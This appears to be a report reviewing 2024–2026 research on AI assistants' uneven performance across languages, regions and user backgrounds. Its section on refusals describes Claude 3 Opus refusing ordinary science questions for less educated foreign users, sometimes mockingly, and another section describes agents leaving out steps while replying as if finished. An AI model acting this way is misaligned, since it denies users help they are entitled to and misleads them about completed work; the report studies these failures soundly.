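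Agents sometimes switched to another language, which was English about nine times in ten. Many of these switches were short remarks before an action or a plan, such as saying that the agent would now check the weather. They are a small nuisance for users who read English, but users who don't may be unable to follow what the agent is doing.

Agents that use websites have similar trouble. Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites for *LOWAGENT*, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Each site has the same code and the same products or trains in every language. Native speakers reviewed the translations, people completed every task by hand, and programs checked the answers and the resulting state of the site. Faulty translation and uneven judging are therefore less likely to explain the gap here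 than in the tests above.

The table gives each model's success rate in English on the 450 tasks without images, and the change in points for the other languages.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
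| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9 | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

GPT-6 Luna failed 16 per cent of the tasks in English and 32 per cent in Urdu. Its gap was larger than that of the older GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages. Monjur and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy a product within a price limit. It set the price filter in English, but in Bengali it skipped the filter and chose a product that was the right kind but broke the limit.

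These gaps probably overstate what users of the strongest models would see. The Luna models are not OpenAI's most capable, and the researchers ran all the commercial models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Cookie notices and advertisements also hindered the agents more than language did. When the researchers added one of each to every site, Gemini's score fell from around 80 per cent to below 20 in every language, including English.

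*SEATauBench* (2026) translated customer-service tasks into five widely spoken Southeast Asian languages in stages, starting with the conversation alone and then adding the descriptions of the agent's tools and the information it works with. Agents generally succeeded less often as more of the material was translated. A test that translates only the user's messages therefore tends to understate the gap for a business whose records are in Thai or Vietnamese.

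### Code that has to follow local rules

Coding agents understand instructions in major languages nearly as well as in English, but they have more trouble with local conventions that a programmer would not think to spell out. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in ten languages, most of them written by native-speaking programmers about problems they had met in their work. One task is to write a program that breaks Czech text into lines. In Czech typography, a line cannot end with a one-letter preposition, and several similar rules apply. The instructions list a few of these rules, and the agent has to know the rest.

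GPT-5.5 did best of the six models in the paper, passing 63.1 per cent of trials. LILT has since reported 73.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on a slightly larger set. These scores do not measure a language gap, because the tasks have no English counterparts known to be equally difficult. But for three of the languages, the researchers also gave three models the instructions in English translation and left everything else unchanged. Success rates changed by at most 7 points, and usually by less than 5. An earlier study they cite translated English software problems into ten languages and found that success fell by an average of only 1.3 per cent.

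Kim and colleagues also compared 19 of their hardest tasks with 19 hard tasks from an English test. With reasoning on, the three best models passed 60 to 65 per cent of trials on the English tasks and 11 to 36 per cent on the researchers' own. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were chosen. The researchers had classed their own tasks as hard because six models, including these three, usually failed them, so low scores were inevitable.

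Language seems to affect how well models explain code more than how well they write it. In the starkest comparison in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), the same model wrote correct comments on code 81 per cent of the time in English and 11 per cent of the time in Chinese. Outside English, models made more language mistakes and more often described things the code did not do. There is an enormous amount of Chinese text online, but according to the study, little of it is the commented code this task requires, partly because open-source projects discourage languages other than English.

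### Writing and translation

Skorobogat and colleagues (April 2026) used round-trip translation to show how steeply the quality of models' writing falls in languages with little text. The models translated each of 200 English texts, ranging from scientific abstracts to slang, through a chain of four languages and back into English. The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. An AI judge started each text at 100 points and deducted 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text passed if it kept at least 80 points.

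The table gives the percentage of texts that passed. The first two columns of figures each average three chains.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | African | South American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
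| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Four of the five models pass between 89 and 97 per cent of texts on the high-resource chains, but between 30.5 and 78.5 per cent on the African chain. A test limited to high-resource languages would therefore show only modest differences between these four models.

A chain of translations overstates the problem for someone who needs only one. If each of the five translations independently kept the meaning 90 per cent of the time, only 59 per cent of texts would keep their meaning through the whole chain (0.9⁵), which is about what Gemma 4 achieved on the African chain. The method also can't show which language caused the errors. Portuguese and Spanish are unlikely to be the main sources of error in the South American chain, so its results mostly reflect Quechua and Guarani.

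Informal writing was the hardest kind to translate. People write this way to friends and customers, but exams never test it. Across 22 model versions, an average of 31 per cent of informal texts passed, compared with 62 per cent of texts that tested plain literal meaning. Reasoning before translating often made translations of informal texts worse.

Skorobogat and colleagues support their method with a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and users' votes on LMArena. But that comparison covered only three models in seven large languages, including French and Korean, so it is weak evidence that the scores would match the opinions of Hausa or Guarani speakers.

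### What native speakers think

In one recent study, native speakers' ratings of AI writing fell steeply between languages within a single region. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini write short texts in languages of Southeast Asia. Two native speakers of each language rated the texts for fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average ratings when the models received only a topic and a length. The last column shows how many of the models' words were missing from a dictionary of the language.

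| Language | 5-word sentences | 15-word sentences | Paragraphs | Words not in dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.76 | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.74 | 4.72 | 2% |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.39 | 25% |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.42 | 37% |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.85 | 2.63 | 41% |

Four of these languages are from Indonesia. A shopkeeper in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, can get nearly perfect Indonesian from an assistant but only halting Acehnese, which gets worse as the text gets longer. The models may be filling gaps in their Acehnese vocabulary with Indonesian words, since models often slip into a more widely used language when writing in a smaller one. Including open models would widen the range in quality further. The researchers dropped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B after a trial in which both wrote much less fluently, especially in the smaller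 languages.

Each language had different raters, so the difference between 3.96 for Javanese and 3.50 for Minangkabau may partly reflect stricter raters. The two Javanese raters did not agree closely either (a correlation of 0.37). Small dictionaries also omit legitimate words, which inflates the last column. But these problems are unlikely to explain the 2-point difference between Indonesian and Acehnese paragraphs. The study has no English ratings, though Indonesian scored so close to the maximum that English could hardly do better.

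A model can be fluent in a widely spoken language and still write unnaturally. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers who had specialised in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems without knowing where each poem came from. With two points for first place and one for second, human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge and GPT-5.2's unaided poems 26.2. Poems that GPT-5.2 wrote with guidance on form averaged 45.0, not significantly below the human poems. This is evidence of a shortfall in GPT-5.2's Korean writing but not of a gap between Korean and English, because English readers might rank its English poems just as low.

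### Advice and safeguards

Advice depends on the same abilities as these tasks, but a mistake can harm the user much more. An assistant can lose a detail of the question. In several translations of the cab request, the word "to" disappeared, and agents listed cities the owner had only departed from. In a question about medicine, losing "before" or "without" could be dangerous. The assistant may also find the right answer and then drop a qualification when putting it into the user's language. Asking again is not a reliable check, since most of the agents on the phone tasks repeated their failures.

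The results for agents and translation are only indirect evidence about advice. A direct test, like a translated exam, has to change only the language of the question. For example, a voter in Arizona has the same registration deadline whether they ask in English or Spanish. Graders have to check for omissions as well as errors, because an answer about chest pain can be entirely true and still fail to tell the user to call an ambulance.

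Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people at risk, but the research on unsafe content that Badhe and colleagues cite suggests that this training carries over imperfectly to low-resource languages. This weakness could harm people who ask for help in the only language they speak, although public discussion tends to focus on those who switch languages to get around a refusal.

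## How much do assistants know about places outside the rich English-speaking world?

A user in Addis Ababa may write perfect English and still get poor answers, because the questions are about Ethiopian law, prices, crops or customs. To measure this, researchers have to vary the place a question is about but keep the language the same. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote the questions, and the researchers asked each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English and in the four languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for eight models.

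| Language of the question | United States | Britain | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got between 66 and 79 per cent right in English on the two rich countries, but only 28 or 29 per cent on Nigeria.

In English, the average model scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or the United States. Asking the Nigerian questions in Yoruba instead of English lowered the score by another 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models already had few correct answers about Nigeria to lose. Switching to Yoruba reduced the number of correct answers by about 45 per cent whichever country the questions were about, while changing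 the country reduced it by about 60 per cent. Letting the models answer the Yoruba questions in English raised their score on Nigeria by only 1.9 points, so their errors were not simply failures to express known facts in Yoruba.

The test is narrow, since one survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers before people checked them, so those answers may favour figures that are easy to find online. These weaknesses could explain some of the gap, but probably not 30 points.

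The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions on politics and 96 per cent of those on culture, but only 26 per cent of those on official statistics. Models do poorly on local numbers everywhere. In *LocalBench* (2025), a test about American counties that Afolabi and colleagues cite, models scored up to 56.8 per cent on narrative questions and under 15.5 per cent on numerical ones. But this general weakness cannot explain why the same statistical questions were so much easier for Britain than for Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues suspect the reason is that African statistics mostly sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from prose, but they did not test this.

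### Exams from 86 countries

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) covers many more places and subjects. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, about twice as many languages as the original INCLUDE of 2024. Native speakers and regional associations gathered the questions from school and university exams, professional certification exams and licence tests, and native speakers checked that the questions had been copied correctly. About 78 per cent of the questions are new to public benchmarks.

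To separate missing knowledge from weak language ability, the researchers had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English and sort the questions into four types. *Region-agnostic* questions, such as sums, have the same answer everywhere. *Region-conditional* questions, such as the speed limit or the voting age, have answers that depend on the place. *Region-anchored* questions ask for widely documented facts about a place, such as its capital. *Region-embedded* questions ask for facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages. The last column gives results for region-embedded questions translated into English, and the other columns give results for questions in their original language.

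| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded | Embedded, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

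The four commercial models scored between 11 and 17 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Some of this drop follows from the definitions, because GPT-5.5 labelled a question region-embedded when it judged that English sources seldom cover the answer, and models are likely to have missed such facts. The labels are reasonably consistent. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them about 80 per cent of the time.

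All four commercial models scored 6 to 12 points higher on region-embedded questions in the original language than in English. An Ethiopian who asks about local customs in English may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in Amharic. But translation probably causes some of this difference. Nobody checked all the English versions. The largest subject in the test is language and linguistics, and a question about spelling or grammar can stop making sense when translated into English. Gemini also scored 5.6 points lower in English on region-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge.

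Most of the open models did better in English. Romanou and colleagues wanted to know whether these models had trouble reaching regional facts in particular, or trouble with the language in general. They took the questions that a model got right in English and worked out what share of them it got wrong in the original language. They called this share D and compared it for two kinds of question:

Δ = D(regional) − D(region-agnostic)

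For Qwen3 32B, D was 32.7 per cent on regional questions and 26.9 per cent on region-agnostic ones. The difference, Δ, was 5.8 points, the largest of any model. Weak command of the language therefore explains most of these failures. Larger open models answered more questions correctly, but there was no reliable evidence that size narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

On some questions, models fail in both languages. Romanou and colleagues call a question *knowledge-dark* if 23 models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either English or the original language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6 per cent were knowledge-dark. The share was 34 per cent for Ghana, 30 per cent for Nigeria and 25 per cent for Ethiopia.

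The best models may know some of these answers. Nineteen of the 23 models were open, many of them small. If only the four commercial models got a question right, the group would score 17 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A wrong answer key would also make the models seem not to know an answer, and some exams show signs of problems. No model scored above 32 per cent on the questions in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, and the best score in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, was 27 per cent. Gemini probably understands Galician better than that.

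Romanou and colleagues warn against using their scores to compare countries, because each country's questions come from different exams on different subjects. The same caution applies to the shares of dark questions. Their strongest results compare types of question or two versions of the same question. They ran GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, and developers have since released stronger models, so the best assistants probably score higher now.

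### Earlier tests, and what has changed since

The most quoted figures on everyday knowledge come from BLEnD, a test published in 2024. Native speakers wrote its questions about food, sport, family, school, work and holidays, for instance what time people usually have dinner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79 per cent of the questions about the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. The report does not name the models or the language they worked in.

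*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reran the original questions on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and added more places. At least five local people supplied the accepted answers for each new place. The table shows what percentage of GPT-4.1's short answers were correct.

| Place and local language | In the local language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 80.2 |
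| Australia | – | 72.0 |
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 64.4 | 61.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 35.4 | 42.2 |

The score for Ethiopia is now well above 12 per cent, but in English it is still 38 points below that for the United States. National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4.1 scored higher in English on the Philippines than on Japan.

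The marking makes the gaps look larger. A program accepted only answers that matched those of the local participants, and when one team had people mark its Persian answers instead, the score rose by 18 points. The question format also affects the gap. When GPT-4.1 had four options to choose from, it scored 85 per cent on Morocco and 90 per cent on Australia, a gap of 5 points instead of 29. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that BLEnD's questions name the culture they are about. Real users may not think to give the model that hint, so the test could hide part of a gap.

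Newer models' scores on the original questions are hard to trust. The questions have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think developers may have trained some recent models on them. One team's system, built on GPT-5.2, scored 97.8 per cent on Ethiopia and 100 per cent on China, but averaged 59.5 per cent on the new places.

WorldBench, also from 2024, asked models for World Bank statistics about different countries. Models made more errors on poorer countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *BRoverbs* (2025). Models also know less about some rich countries outside the English-speaking world. In TiEBe, a test about news events, they recalled American events much better than French or Brazilian ones, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports. The closest current equivalent to WorldBench is the African test by Afolabi and colleagues,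 which takes some of its figures from the same World Bank database. Claude Opus 5's score of 26 per cent on that test suggests that models still recall such figures poorly. But the test includes no rich countries, so it can't show whether the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed.

### Restaurants that assistants leave out

When an assistant leaves a place out of its recommendations, local businesses can lose customers. The Safety Report warns that models under-represent places with disadvantaged populations, citing a 2025 study by Dudy and colleagues called *Unequal Opportunities*. It gives the example of a model that might fail to recommend restaurants in poorer areas. Earlier, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) found that models rated poorer areas unfairly low on a range of topics, and *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that models' travel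 recommendations mirrored economic inequality between places.

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested five models' restaurant recommendations for 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. The recommendations were for 320 invented users who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby. Of the suggestions, 31 per cent could not be matched to any real local restaurant. On average, 94 per cent of a neighbourhood's restaurants were never suggested to any of the 320 users. The two newest models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still left out 91 and 90 per cent.

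The models omitted more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. Median household income made no significant difference once the analysis held visits and reviews constant. But if restaurants in poor areas attract fewer reviews, assistants will still recommend them less often.

Giving the models real restaurants to choose from solved only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues listed 100 in each neighbourhood and had the models pick ten for each user. The models stopped inventing restaurants, but still never picked 41.5 per cent of those on the list, even though 3,200 picks were enough to choose each one 32 times. All five cities are American, and restaurants in a city with fewer online reviews might be even harder to discover this way.

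### Does web search close the gap?

Web search did little to improve GPT-6 Luna's answers about restaurants. With search on, it invented significantly fewer restaurants in only two of the five cities and left out significantly more real ones in three. A likely reason is that search leads to the same well-reviewed places the model could already name.

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outside sources help models check facts. Three models judged 600 news claims, half of them false, under three conditions: from memory, with access to Wikipedia, and with the relevant news article in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. "North" means North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and "South" means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

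| Model | Memory, North | Memory, South | Wikipedia, North | Wikipedia, South | Article, North | Article, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 23.3 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 | 34.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 72.0 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

Access to Wikipedia widened Claude's gap from 14 to 29 points and Llama's slightly, and left GPT-4o's at 19. Accuracy fell mainly because the models more often answered "unclear", which counted as a mistake. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 claims, often reasonably, because Wikipedia does not cover most local news stories. These models date from 2024, and an assistant that can search the whole web today would probably do better. The results in the last two columns are more likely to hold for current models. When given the right article, all three models judged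 claims from the South almost as well as claims from the North, so the main difficulty is finding that article.

In the competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues ran, one team found that looking things up in a collection of documents improved answers about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes made answers about Britain and the United States worse. The system built on GPT-5.2 also looked things up, but its average of 59.5 per cent on the new places was no higher than GPT-4.1's without documents.

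For a search to succeed, somebody must have published the answer and kept it current, the search engine has to find it, and the model has to read it correctly. The chances of getting through each step multiply:

chance of success = chance it is online and current × chance of finding it × chance of reading it correctly

Suppose that 95 per cent of the questions people ask in London have a current answer online, compared with 50 per cent in Kano. If search finds 90 per cent of those answers and the model reads 98 per cent of what it finds correctly, it will answer 84 per cent of the questions correctly in London and 44 per cent in Kano. Even with perfect search and reading, it could answer only 50 per cent of the questions in Kano.

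This morning's maize price in a Kano market may exist only in conversations and phone messages. A by-law may be available only in print, or the web may hold an old version with no sign that the council has since amended it. Badhe and colleagues note that some regions put their historical records online late or only in part. They also cite research in which models that did well on bar exam questions made up answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures.

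Search should help more with official statistics, because every figure in *NaijaFacts* is public. Afolabi and colleagues expect looking up figures in official tables to work better than more pretraining, but they did not test any model with search. It is hard to say how much of the gap search removes without an experiment that asks current assistants the same questions about Nigeria and Britain with search on and off.

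### What users can fairly expect

People know less about distant places than about their own. A lawyer in Seattle knows little about tenancy law in Kano, and nobody blames the lawyer for that. By the same reasoning, an assistant built in California could be excused for knowing more about California than about northern Nigeria.

But a company that offers its assistant in Nigeria serves people who live there and could ask a neighbour, a local official or a lawyer instead. A model's knowledge also doesn't depend much on where its developer is based. Of the three American models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, two scored higher on the United States than on Britain, by 1 and 7 points, and the third scored 8 points lower. The European and Chinese models also did badly on Nigeria.

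It is reasonable to expect an assistant to handle a country's published laws and statistics about as well for Nigeria as for Britain, because developers can obtain those documents. It would be unreasonable to demand equal knowledge of every place, since no developer can train a model on a by-law that nobody has put online. Where the record is missing or out of date, the assistant should tell the user and not fill the gap with another country's rule. *NaijaFacts* cannot show how often models would do this, because it instructed them to give only the answer. Developers could also publish scores by country, as Anthropic does by language, so that people know how far to rely on a product before they use it.

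A strict legal standard could leave people in small markets worse off if companies responded by withdrawing, because a mediocre assistant may still be better than none. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts 52 countries with government initiatives to promote local cultures and languages in AI or to stop AI tools from stereotyping or excluding people. But it finds that governments do not yet require developers to build for local languages and cultures, test how well their systems serve them, or remedy failures.

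## Do people who write or present themselves differently get worse answers?

An assistant can give two people different answers to the same question in the same language because it also has clues about who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by placing a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Poole-Dayan presented the work at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026, but it tested models in use in 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model.

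The supposed users in the main experiment were a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and a Russian villager with little schooling and halting English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On SciQ, the drop in accuracy was clearest for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4.

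A further experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
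| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude failed to correctly answer 5 per cent of the science questions for the more educated Iranian user and 31 per cent for the less educated one. GPT-4's results were nearly the same for all four users. Llama scored 12 to 23 points lower on SciQ when given any biography, even that of a well-educated American, and did best on TruthfulQA for the less educated Iranian. The extra text itself seems to have interfered with Llama's answers.

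The size of the effect also depends on the biography. Claude scored 69 per cent on SciQ for less educated Iranians with one set of biographies and about 80 per cent with another. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ for less educated users in the latter set, but showed no significant loss in the other two experiments. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* therefore slightly overstates the results when it describes significant drops across all three models and both tests. Claude also did worse for some foreign users and better for others. On TruthfulQA, it scored 78 per cent without a biography, 72 to 76 per cent for highly educated Iranians and 81 to 82 per cent for highly educated Chinese users.

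### Refusals and mockery

Claude 3 Opus declined to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when no biography was given and between 3.0 and 3.8 per cent for the other groups. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2 per cent of questions from anyone, and Llama fewer than 2 per cent. Refusals counted against accuracy, so they account for part of Claude's lower score. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude refused questions about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the 9/11 attacks that it answered for others. When one of these users asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude recommended a doctor and offered to change the subject.

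Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of those that Claude gave to less educated users. The figure was below 1 per cent for highly educated users and for the other models. Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from the group it refused most often. If the 43.7 per cent figure held for that group, about 5 per cent of its questions got such a reply.

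In some of these replies, Claude may have been playing the user described in the prompt instead of answering them. In one, it writes that it had little schooling and knows more about car repair than biology, which closely matches the Texan's biography. The prompt ran the biography and the question together without explanation, and Claude seems to have taken the biography as its own. Other replies clearly address the user, including one in which Claude refuses to answer because the terminology lies outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

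The researchers suspect, but did not test, that human feedback is part of the cause, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

### What an assistant knows about its user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely describe their lives before asking a science question, and that the model-written biographies they used are caricatures that may exaggerate the results. They argue that the set-up is becoming more realistic as products such as ChatGPT store details about users and reuse them in later conversations.

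How much a model infers about a user depends on the clue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with requests for advice on health, pay and law, and signalled the user's race in four ways. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 per cent of the time when a memory note stated their race, 9.7 per cent when they wrote in African American English, and less than 2 per cent when the clue was an earlier conversation. A stored memory can therefore have much the same effect as users describing themselves in the prompt.

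The choice of clue to a user's identity can reverse a result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, Black users appeared to fare better with at least one clue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Bias was also stronger with highly explicit clues than with subtle ones.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about benefits, health, law, politics and pay to the end of real conversations, including those in PRISM, and compared three open models' answers. Between the groups that differed most, at most 2.5 answers in 50 changed, and recommended salaries differed by no more than $571. Individual conversations had a much larger effect, changing recommended salaries by up to $20,000, and a conversation's topic predicted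 the advice better than the user's background did.

When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess users' traits, it guessed English proficiency better than if it had always picked the most common answer, but it guessed education no better than chance. So a model may notice limited English without being told, but it would probably not know how much schooling the user had. The evidence is limited because PRISM's participants were mostly well educated and the study measured whether advice changed, not whether it was correct.

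The largest gaps Poole-Dayan and colleagues found are therefore a poor guide to what most people experienced in 2024. They are more relevant to assistants that keep a description of the user. Stored history can also do harm. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), models simulating users learned facts less well from an assistant that drew on their history.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the biography experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan et al., 2026), put four questions about quitting smoking to six models in April and May 2026. Each question came from 12 invented people who differed in age and stated expertise. A program counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer mentioned, such as nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

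Five of the six models mentioned fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.2 facts for novices and 2.7 for experts, and Grok 4.3 averaged 6.3 and 5.8. GPT-5.5 was the exception, averaging 4.7 for novices and 4.9 for experts. All six models told novices more often than experts to consult a doctor or other authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69 per cent of answers to novices and 26 per cent of answers to experts.

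These results are the opposite of how Claude 3 Opus treated less educated users, but they don't show that developers have fixed the problem. The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. None of the 12 people wrote broken English, and counting the facts in an answer doesn't show whether they are correct.

### Varieties and styles of English

A person's way of writing, unlike their biography, is present in every message. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles and varieties of English, and checked that each version still asked for the same thing. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate changed, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

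| Way of writing | Answering questions from emails | Using tools in a conversation | Carrying out email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request (success rate) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
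| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Hinting at a request did the most harm overall, so people who think it rude to give orders may get less done than people who don't. Formal wording also did more harm than casual wording, so writing more "properly" did not always get better results. With indirect and formal requests, agents mostly left out necessary steps and did not take significantly more wrong ones. Users could easily miss these omissions because the reply may still sound as if the work is complete.

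A program produced the four regional varieties by applying as many documented features of each as it could, so the text contains more of these features than most people's writing. The test with tools had only 50 conversations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Real users may fare better. The agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested was not significantly less successful with Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians than with Americans, though it did worse with speakers of African American English.

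Other research points to a disadvantage for users of African American English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes ReDial, a 2025 test with more than 1,200 pairs of reasoning questions in standard and African American English, and reports that many models were unreliable on the African American English versions. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models rated standard English as the more likely continuation even after a passage in African American English.

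Models can also be biased against speakers of a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) describe work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but linked their dialect with negative traits. When Haq and Saldías tested two small open models, stating a Black identity raised refusals in one of them, but writing in dialect did not. They also cite estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets.

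This kind of prejudice does not always lead to large differences in decisions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), two models rewrote 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, meant to sound like people who differed in age, location, education and social class. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but no gap exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the facts of a complaint had at least 49 times as much effect as changing its style.

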